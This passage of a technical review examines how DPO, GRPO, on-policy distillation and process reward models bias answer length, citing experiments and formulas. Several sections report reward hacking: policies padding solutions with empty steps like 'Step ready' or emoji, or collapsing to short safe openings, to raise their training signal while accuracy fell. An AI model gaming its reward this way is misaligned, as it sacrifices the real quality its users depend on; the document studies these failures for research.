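Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) present evidence in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* that taste isn't the only cause. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a DPO-trained model and ranked them by its implicit reward. The highest-ranked answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-ranked one, although preferred and rejected responses in the model's training data, UltraFeedback, were nearly balanced in length. The answers compared were always to the same prompt, so the gap can't arise merely because some prompts call for longer answers. But the gap is larger than it would be for an ordinary pair, because it is measured between the extremes of 16 answers.

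Summing the token rewards is not enough by itself to make answers longer, either. Lu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with the same loss. Tulu 2 (13 billion parameters) went from 262 to 372 tokens per answer, while Llama 3 (eight billion) barely changed, from 421 to 422. They attribute Llama's stability to its more thorough earlier training, which had already included preference training.

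Their most controlled experiment changed how tokens were counted while keeping the data fixed. They took two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 27,000 pairs. The preferred response was always longer in one and always shorter in the other. They then trained Tulu 2 with DPO and with their own method, SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks covering maths, instructions, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. Before preference training, the model scored 49.7.

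| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Preferred answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |

When the preferred answers were short, DPO damaged the model and SamPO did not. The pairs and labels were identical, so the way the loss adds up tokens matters. The result is weaker evidence about verbosity, because the comparison doesn't include answer lengths and the two methods performed almost the same when the preferred answers were longer. About 60% of SamPO's recovery came from the instruction benchmark, where DPO scored 6.0 and SamPO scored 33.9. That benchmark includes instructions such as writing more than 400 words, which a model trained to be brief would fail. DPO also applies more downward terms than upward ones to these pairs, and gives the pairs extra weight if token rewards are positive, which could harm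 the model in other ways.

Together, the experiments show that the number of tokens can affect training and that a DPO model can favour long text more than its data does. None of them measures how much each cause contributes to longer answers.

### Penalties, samples and averages

Park and colleagues proposed a length penalty. They assume that the policy should maximize the raters' reward minus α for every token, and derive DPO's loss again from that objective. The only change is an extra term:

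$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\alpha(T_w-T_l)\big)$$

With α at 0.01, a preferred answer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if it is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The penalty replaces the original objective, but the new objective is explicit.

In their experiments, the penalty brought answers much closer to the starting model's length. At the same β, win rates rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The gain was clearer between models with similar answer lengths. Penalized models with a small β matched the length of an unpenalized model with β at 0.5, but their win rates were higher by nearly 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model, so moving further from it doesn't have to make answers longer.

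SamPO removes the difference in token counts instead. If one response has 300 tokens and the other 100, it draws 100 tokens at random from the longer one and compares the two sums. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging, which divides each sum by its own length and multiplies both results by the pair's mean length. If *m*_w and *m*_l are the average token rewards of the two responses, the gaps are:

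$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{SamPO}}]=\min(T_w,T_l)\,(m_w-m_l),\qquad \Delta_{\text{average}}=\frac{T_w+T_l}{2}\,(m_w-m_l)$$

In the opening example, where both averages are 0.01, DPO's gap is 2, while both of these methods give a gap of 0. Both also give up DPO's guarantee that the token rewards sum to the response's score, up to a constant. A long answer that earns extra reward by covering more loses that reward, just as a padded answer does.

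The next table compares the methods after training on UltraFeedback. Win rates are length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Tulu 2, tokens | Tulu 2, win rate | Llama 3, tokens | Llama 3, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| Length penalty | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |
| Averaging | 283 | 14.5% | not reported | not reported |

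SamPO had the best win rates, but on Tulu 2 it removed only 30% of the length that DPO added, while averaging removed 81%. The two methods' expected gaps differ only in scale, so the difference in length must come from that scale or from the random sampling. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because averaging hides the variation among tokens. When they kept the tokens with the largest log-ratios instead of a random sample, answers were 341 tokens long, about the same as with SamPO, but the win rate fell to 14.3%.

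People also preferred SamPO to DPO in a larger test. Thirty annotators judged answers from a 72-billion-parameter model on reading, reasoning and role-play. On average, they accepted 78.2% of the SamPO version's answers and 72.0% of the DPO version's. This supports SamPO as a training method but does not show that length was the reason for the difference.

Results on the older datasets were less consistent. On the Anthropic dialogues, Pythia's answers averaged 250 tokens with DPO, 246 with the length penalty and 113 with SamPO. The generation limit was 256 tokens, so most DPO answers probably reached it and their natural length is unknown. The penalty barely reduced the average, although it had worked for Park and colleagues with the same model, dataset and penalty strength. On Reddit summaries, SamPO's outputs won more often than DPO's but were longer, at 70 tokens against 54, so equal token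 counts don't guarantee shorter text.

Correcting for length can also make answers too short. SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability and uses no reference model, produced dialogue answers averaging 15 tokens. In one case it wrote "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred answer was "I'll give you the links." GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers over the starting model's in 79% of comparisons, so a high win rate did not guarantee a useful answer.

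### When the model labels its own training data

DICE, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses DPO's implicit reward to rank new answers from the model, which ordinary DPO never does during training. It then makes the best and worst answers into a new preference pair and runs DPO again. If the reward favours long answers, the next model learns from pairs that favour them too.

DICE therefore subtracts α for every character before ranking, and chooses the α that brings the average length gap between winners and losers closest to zero. With α at 0.023, the gap fell from 1,031 characters to −21. This assumes that better answers are not longer than worse ones on average, which was roughly true of UltraFeedback but may not hold elsewhere.

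The team then trained Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, for one round on pairs it had labelled itself:

| Length adjustment | Average length | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| Chosen by DICE | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Twice as strong | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Without the adjustment, answers were longer and worse on both measures. This is closer to a test of exploitation than a correlation on fixed text is, because training used the reward and an outside judge compared the results. But it only covers the summed score, because DICE never uses the token rewards separately. Doubling the adjustment cut the raw win rate below the 10.7% the model had before this round. When the team mixed in an equal share of the original human-preference data, the chosen adjustment still reduced length from 2,600 to 1,848 and raised the length-adjusted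 win rate from 15.9% to 19.0%, but the raw win rate fell from 19.1% to 17.7%.

The implicit reward can be useful despite its bias towards length. It matched GPT-4o's preference on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the model's answers, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The comparison favoured the implicit reward, though, because DICE had used it to select those pairs.

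### Bias substitution

The 2024 studies mostly judged remedies by length and win rate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ask whether penalizing one flaw pushes the policy towards another. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and an explicit reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

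As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became less reliable as a sign of which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the model's tendency to give way to a user's opinion did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

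Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score text without hedges as confident. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact or mention an alternative. A run that penalized confidence as well as length would help separate these explanations.

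They also prove that scores on a fixed set of text cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the test includes each response's true quality. Their proof constructs four cases that differ only in the reference model and give identical test results but produce different trained policies. The correction succeeds cleanly in the first case, improves quality but shifts the bias in the second, shifts the bias without improving quality in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to examine text from policies trained with and without the correction, and measure other traits as well as length. The contrast Park and colleagues found between dataset responses and the model's own answers illustrates why the choice of text matters in practice.

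Averages can also hide a remaining length bias. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that subtracts a fitted length trend from a reward model's scores. Across five reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 with all prompts pooled. Within individual prompts, however, four of the corrected models favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. DICE's average gap of −21 could similarly combine prompts where the labels favour long answers with prompts where they favour short ones.

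The 2026 work confirms the earlier concern about length and changes what counts as a successful remedy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of such corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution or measured the trained policy's confidence. Their own training run did not use DPO, so it can't show whether DPO's length penalty has the same side effect. Benchmarks from Lu and colleagues, which compare the penalty with plain DPO, give a partial check. With the penalty, Tulu 2's maths score was 2.7 points lower. Llama 3's maths score was 0.5 points higher, but its instruction score was 5.0 lower. Averaged over the five benchmarks, scores fell by 0.2 points for Tulu 2 and 0.9 for Llama 3, with nothing close to the 15-point fall on TriviaQA.

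## Length when token terms are averaged

Averaging stops a response from gaining or losing simply because it has more terms to add up, but it also gives each token of a long response less weight. GRPO shows the effect in its simplest form because all the tokens of a response share one advantage. For response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, in a group of *G* responses, that advantage is:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

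The loss then averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the group. A response of *T*ᵢ tokens therefore contributes *A*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ per token. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half the group is right, the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
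| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Each token of the long wrong answer takes a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one takes. The weights still add up to −1 in both cases, but a choice such as the first word gets only its own token's share. Leaving aside clipping, a response's contribution to the update is:

$$\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})=\frac{A_i}{T_i}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

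Averaging the token terms over a response gives the same update as dividing its advantage *A*ᵢ by its length *T*ᵢ, which changes the objective. The new objective favors longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

At the start of a response, these two preferences can cancel. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if answers of every length are equally likely to be right, training favours no particular length. Once the text contains a mistake that the policy is unlikely to correct, only the preference for long wrong answers remains, and training favours longer responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly describes the bias as minor in GRPO because right and wrong samples roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. There, right answers dominate the updates and responses get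 shorter.

### Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias in a study of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that it was developing reasoning skills. The paper argues that dividing by length could account for part of the growth.

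Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a fixed maximum length instead of each answer's own length. Dividing by this constant is harmless, as noted earlier. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. Dividing by it gives these very easy or very hard questions extra weight.

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths with both methods. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Responses from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, given extra maths text before training, also grew more under GRPO.

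Both runs used the same reward, so this is good evidence that the update rule affects length. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO removes two things at once. It also does not show exploitation as defined earlier, because padding cannot raise a reward for correct answers and the comparison doesn't track whether the length-divided advantage rose. The growth shared by both runs needs another explanation, perhaps that harder problems take more working out.

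Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same length, so dividing by length is harmless. If a study compares PPO with one preference score to PPO with token rewards, both runs could therefore have this length bias.

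### Does the division explain longer reasoning?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response has more terms in its sum as well as a larger denominator. That is true, but the calculation above includes both and still leaves *A*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ. Their alternative explanation is that a wrong answer's end marker gets a negative advantage, so training makes stopping less likely. This is true of a single update but not of the average update. If the answer will be wrong whether the policy stops or continues, then without dividing by length, both choices get the same negative advantage when sampled, and the average change in the probability of stopping is zero.

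They also trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters using PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response received a reward of −0.5, yet responses grew longer as the loss fell. In their approximation, the average loss is

$$L\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where *R* is the final reward minus the value function's last estimate, and λ is PPO's weighting factor of 0.95. If *R* is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. The experiment shows that length can grow without any gain in reward. But the loss is itself an average over tokens, so it would fall with length whatever had made the responses longer. Fatemi and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because, in their view, the pressure comes from the way the loss is computed and not from a badly designed reward. It also falls outside the definition of exploitation used here, since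 the reward never rose. GRPO has no such effect on problems the model never solves, since all the advantages are zero.

Measurements of answer length provide some evidence of the bias. *R²PO* (2026), which presents another training method, compares GRPO with the starting model in a small check on 100 school-level maths problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones when it trained a Qwen3 model with GRPO's averaging. A length gap alone is weak evidence, though, because hard problems tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong. Fatemi and colleagues found gaps in every model they tested, including Phi-4, whose answers to one set of maths problems averaged 529 tokens when right and 1,107 when wrong.

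Training against wrong answers also seems to increase length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method, and the version that used wrong answers as well as right ones produced longer outputs. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same accuracy trends with and without dividing by length, suggesting that the division affects output length more than ability.

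*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that answers also lengthened on questions the model always answered correctly, where every GRPO advantage is zero and the formula therefore favors no particular length. These answers also used words such as "wait" and "however" more often. The paper attributes this to training on hard questions, which makes these words more likely everywhere because all questions share one network. A question's own advantages therefore can't always explain why its answers lengthen, but the division could still have started the growth on the hard questions.

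Some of the extra text is probably useful. When *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) raised the length limit, average responses grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 55% to 62%. In *Logic-RL* (2025), by contrast, one model's responses lengthened without any gain in accuracy, while another became more accurate as its responses shortened. Dividing by length does lead to long wrong answers, but it doesn't explain longer reasoning in general.

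### Other ways to average

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens in long and short responses to the same prompt get equal weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation* that right or wrong responses, whichever are longer, then dominate the update. If right answers average 100 tokens and an equal number of wrong ones average 1,000, ten times as many terms lower probabilities as raise them. The exact gradient has the same imbalance, so it isn't an error in itself, but it can make training less stable. *ΔL Normalization* describes a similar trade-off, in which existing rules are either biased or noisy.

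Their own rule averages the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six maths and coding benchmarks:

| Model and training data | Average per response | Average over all tokens | Balanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
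| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Averaging per response finished ahead of averaging over all tokens in three of the four settings, although averaging over all tokens reached the higher peak in three. The balanced rule finished best in three settings, but it doesn't remove dilution entirely. If all the wrong answers in a group get longer, each of their tokens receives a smaller penalty.

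Practical advice remains contradictory. *What Broke & Why*, a guide from November 2026, blames averaging over all tokens for the bias that Dr. GRPO was built to remove, and recommends averaging per response. But Liu and colleagues found the bias in per-response averaging, which gives each response equal weight but does not necessarily treat the choices within it equally.

### Scoring tokens with a teacher

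In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. The score of a token is:

$$a_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A token scores +0.69 if the teacher gives it a probability of 20% and the student gives it 10%. The formula resembles DPO's token reward, but it uses no preference score and has no total to divide among tokens. Length problems here must therefore come from the token scores or from how training combines them, not from people's preference for long answers.

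When the student writes the text, the average score at any position is minus the KL divergence from student to teacher, so it is never positive. Summing the scores would therefore penalize every extra token on average, until the two models agree. Many implementations lose this penalty because they give each token only its own score and ignore the scores that follow. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that this shortcut never pushes harder towards stopping than the exact gradient, and usually pushes less. Suppose the student stops with a probability of 20%, and continuing would add an expected future divergence of 5. The missing push on the end marker's logit is 0.2 × 0.8 × 5, or 0.8. They offer this as a possible cause of early length growth, not as proof that responses must lengthen.

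The same omission would affect a method that splits a preference score across tokens and uses each token's reward directly as its advantage. RED avoids this in principle because it trains with PPO, which also counts later rewards.

### Long wrong answers and short safe ones

The clearest case of exploitation comes from a July 2026 study by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. They trained small Qwen3 students on maths with teachers from the same family, and averaged the token scores over the response. Suppose the reasoning in a wrong answer takes *T*₀ tokens with a total score of *S*, and filler with an average score of *f* per token extends the answer to *T* tokens. The average over the whole answer is then:

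$$\frac{S+f\,(T-T_0)}{T}$$

If the scores of 200 reasoning tokens total −100, their average is −0.5. Adding 1,800 filler tokens that each score 0 raises the average to −0.05. The study concludes that padding can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, but that holds only if the filler scores about zero. If the filler averages −0.3, the same padding raises the answer's average only to −0.32, and no amount of it can raise the average above −0.3. Repetitive text may well score near zero, since both models predict it easily.

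In one run, responses grew until they reached the length limit. Many ended before giving an answer, and accuracy collapsed while the average advantage kept rising. In another run, the student came to write very short, safe text, and the advantage again rose as accuracy fell. An opening such as "We are given the problem" scores well because the teacher would probably write it too, and stopping there avoids reasoning steps that might score badly.

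Both runs fit the definition of exploitation, because the student raised its training signal while an independent measure of quality fell. They don't show that averaging alone was responsible, since the study has no matching run without it. One remedy clipped extreme token scores, and the other compressed them with a logarithm, so −9 became −2.3. With the teacher from the short-answer run, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 28.1% with the original scores, 28.6% with clipping and 30.4% with compression. The 28.1% presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. Accuracy rose even though both remedies kept the averaging, so extreme token scores probably contributed to the problem.

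Averaging dilutes preference scores in the same way. A response with a score of −3 averages −0.03 per token over 100 tokens and −0.003 over 1,000, however accurately a method divides the score among them. The policy collapses to a safe opening only if token rewards are also high early on and nothing ties their total to the quality of the finished response. Training on returns, with token rewards that sum exactly to the response's score, would still penalize the policy for omitting the answer.

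### Two markers for the same ending

Yang and colleagues traced another kind of length growth to mismatched end markers. A base model, which has had only general pretraining, often ends its text with one special token, while a chat-trained model from the same family ends its turn with another. Suppose both models have an 80% probability of stopping, but the teacher gives the student's marker only 0.1%. The student's marker then scores log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, even though both models are equally likely to stop.

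In a run with a Qwen3 base student and a chat-trained teacher, the student's probability for its own stop marker fell from about 0.8 to almost zero. The student initially gave the teacher's stop marker a probability of about 1 in 100 billion, so it almost never sampled that marker and could not easily switch to it. Responses often contained the correct answer early and then repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

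The team tested the cause by changing only how end markers were treated. Letting the student stop on either marker made almost no difference, because the scores stayed the same. Summing the two markers' probabilities and scoring them as one action kept the stopping probability from collapsing and brought length close to the teacher's. The correction also worked for Gemma 3 and, less completely, for Llama 3.2. Checking the configuration files would not have revealed the problem, because they list the same markers for both Gemma models, even though the models usually end with different ones.

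This is strong causal evidence that one badly scored token can change a policy's behaviour. It does not show exploitation, because accuracy gains sometimes persisted despite the extra length, and the study did not show the training signal rising as quality fell. The mismatch isn't the only cause of length growth. In a run with K2-Horizon, another model family, the student learned the teacher's marker, but late in training it almost stopped using either marker. The correction did not prevent this, and the cause is unknown. The mismatch also doesn't readily explain the long answers in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, because both models in that run were chat-trained.

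DPO is less prone to this fault because its reference model is normally an earlier copy of the policy, with the same tendencies. The risk is greater when token rewards are computed from two models at different stages of training, such as a base model and a chat model. Developers of such methods should check the end marker's reward separately.

### Instability and persistent disagreement

*SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also reports sharp rises in length, repetition and truncation. Some of the growth was faithful imitation, because the teacher can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, far beyond the students' limits. Some was not, such as the 972 identical self-checks that followed one correct answer. Removing the teacher's scores from end markers helped but did not stop the growth. A penalty for moving away from the initial student brought truncation close to zero. One student's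 task performance improved modestly even as its text degenerated, and another's declined, so the results show unstable training more clearly than exploitation. They also suggest that the KL penalty common in preference training may hide faults in token rewards by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

Equal shares and teacher scores can also interfere with each other. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO's response-level advantage with a teacher's token-level signal and found that the two pushed in opposite directions at about 40% of positions. Some runs improved at first and then collapsed. As far as the results show, the policy was not gaming either signal. A developer who combines preference scores divided among tokens with a separate response reward could face the same conflict, and a collapse would not by itself mean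 that the policy had found a loophole.

Large token scores can have little effect on behaviour. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for tokens on which a Qwen3 student and its teacher still disagreed after distillation had levelled off. The top 100 kinds of token made up about 18% of the student's output and 60% of the remaining divergence. They included maths delimiters, Markdown symbols, line breaks, digits, and words such as "So" and "Wait". Their median divergence fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 between two checkpoints, while the median for rare tokens with high divergence fell from 2.02 to 0.85.

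The team then banned 200 candidate tokens one at a time. Only 3.5% of the bans lowered accuracy on a maths benchmark by a percentage point or more. Excluding these tokens and their surroundings from training lowered accuracy somewhat, but much less than excluding randomly chosen passages of similar length and frequency. Most of this signal was therefore wasted on style, and the student did not exploit it. This complicates the earlier reports of large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks, because a token can keep a large score without the policy writing it more often.

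### Averaging with a learned score

In preference training, the response score may itself depend on length, a problem that checkable answers avoid. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) replaced the check on maths answers with a learned score. Among correct responses, this score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for those near the length limit. With four increasingly strong corrections for this dependence, response length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%, respectively. The paper calls both the shortening and the lengthening exploitation of the reward. Training with GRPO on preference scores would combine this bias with the one from dividing by length, and the two could reinforce or mask each other.

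Dividing by length can also hurt performance. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) divided its token-weighted DPO scores by response length, and results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard fell significantly. The paper attributes the drop to training that maximized the average reward per token at the expense of the total. The division also weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which may have contributed to the drop.

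The graded correction in *Unlocking the Critic* would also be a good test of averaging. A developer could keep the preference score and the typical update size fixed and train three models: one with each response's sum undivided, one with it divided by the square root of the response's length, and one with it divided by the full length. If low-scoring responses grew longer from each model to the next, the division would be the likely cause.

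## Training experiments: adding up step scores rewards filler

Adding up step scores avoids the dilution that comes with averaging, but it rewards extra steps whenever the scores are positive. A process reward model (PRM) often estimates the probability that a step is correct, so its scores fall between 0 and 1. A score of 0.12 means the step is probably bad, but the step still adds 0.12 to the sum. Stopping adds 0, the same as a step that the PRM scores as certainly wrong.

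With enough filler, a wrong solution can outscore a right one. Suppose a right answer earns 5, each step earns its score, and a five-step solution scores 0.95 on every step. The solution totals 9.75 if its answer is right and 4.75 if it is wrong. Adding 42 steps that score 0.12 each raises the wrong solution's total to 9.79. Subtracting a baseline does not remove the incentive to add filler, because it lowers the advantages of stopping and of continuing by the same amount.

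### Single words and emoji

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths questions. In one run, they rewarded only right answers. In another, they also added the PRM's score at the end of each step, weighted as in the example above.

With step scores, the responses became much longer and had many more steps. Many steps were short and did nothing to solve the problem, and as the responses grew, the model wrote steps that were just a single word or an emoji. After one pass through the data, the share of problems it solved in MATH, a set of competition questions, had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%. The run that rewarded only right answers reached 30.6%.

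One response, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, had a return of 146.42. A step can score at most 1 and a right answer adds 5, so the response must have had more than 140 steps. The PRM gave low scores to steps near the end, such as "Step ready" (0.12) and "Step nothing" (0.13), and these raised the return only because the scores were added up. But it wrongly scored the first five steps between 0.93 and 0.98, when they were hardly better. They named things to do, such as "Find known numbers" and "Solve", without doing them.

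To check that padding was enough to raise the return, the team edited a finished solution to a word problem about sharing baseball cards. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done." to the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence. With summed step scores, the first two edits raised the return far above the original solution's. This test used fixed text, but in the training run a policy responded to the same incentive. Filler raised its reward while its accuracy fell, and the comparison run without step scores improved, so the run meets the definition of exploitation.

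The PRM's training labels may have contributed. The team sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. A solution can usually still reach the right answer after repeating a harmless step, so the repeated step would also be labelled correct, even if it didn't help.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies that keep the PRM and change only how its scores enter the reward. The Clip mechanism subtracts a threshold η from the score *r*ₖ of step *k* and sets anything above zero to zero:

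$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0)$$

Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps cost something, so no amount of padding can raise the total. The Delta mechanism gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. In a response with *K* steps, the rewards are:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}}=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}$$

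The last step's score drops out because the reward for a right answer already covers it. The return from step *k* telescopes:

$$(r_k-r_{k+1})+(r_{k+1}-r_{k+2})+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_k$$

Only the step's own score remains, however many steps follow. Over the whole response, the step rewards add up to the score of the first step.

The next table compares these rules with a sum and an average. The plain solution uses the five scores from the sequence question (0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93). The padding and the Clip threshold of 0.9 are invented.

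| Response | Sum | Average | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 4.8 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |
| With 100 empty steps scoring 0.15 | 19.8 | 0.19 | −75 | 0.98 |
| With 100 repeats of a step scoring 0.97 | 101.8 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.98 |

Averaging step scores penalizes low-scoring filler but slightly favours repeating a good step. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness when they scored edited solutions by averaging, where a version that repeated the last sentence enough times scored higher. With a length penalty, padded text scored higher than unpadded text in all three tests.

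Delta caps the gain from padding but doesn't quite remove it. As with Attention Based Credit, the rewards depend on text that the policy has not written yet, so Delta isn't potential-based shaping. Suppose a step scores 0.9 and completes a right answer. The step's return is 5 if the response ends there and 5.9 if the policy adds another step. Clipping the scores before applying Delta removes this gain, because no clipped score is above zero.

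Accuracy on MATH after training with each reward was as follows:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| With summed step scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| With normalized step scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

With the same kind of PRM, training collapsed when the team summed the step scores and stayed stable when they used Delta, so faulty scores cannot be the whole explanation. However, Delta also limits the total step reward to at most 1, compared with 5 for a right answer, so training may have been stable partly because the step scores mattered less. A run that summed the scores with a much smaller weight would have separated the two effects.

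The remedies did more to stop the step scores from doing harm than to improve accuracy. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, training with both Clip and Delta raised MATH accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points over rewarding right answers alone when the models always chose the most probable token. The gain was 1.2 points when the models sampled their answers.

### Taking the lowest score instead

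Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start from a mismatch. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, but in training they add the scores up. The paper's method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. With *r*ₜ as the score of step *t*, γ as the discount and *w* as the position of the worst step, the two returns are:

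$$G_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=t}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i,\qquad G_t^{\text{min}}=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

The paper illustrates the difference with a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps think about the problem and the other six try to solve it. Unlike the PRM in the previous experiments, this one gives wrong steps negative scores. There is no discount:

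| Step | Score | Sum-form return | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the sum, the thinking steps have positive returns and every solution step, including the correct fourth step, has a negative return. Training makes the policy more likely to think and less likely to attempt a solution. Under the minimum, everything up to the worst step becomes less likely. Adding filler can't raise the minimum, and doesn't lower it if the filler scores above the worst step.

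The minimum is also a coarse form of credit. It treats the first four steps, which are sound, exactly like the mistake in step 5, much as a single score for the whole response would. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each score by a weight:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

Lower scores get larger weights, and as the temperature *T* approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. At the team's temperature of 0.1, the first five steps in the example get returns of −0.66, the next two get −0.58 and the last two get −0.01. This separates the mistakes only slightly better.

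### Sums against minimums in training

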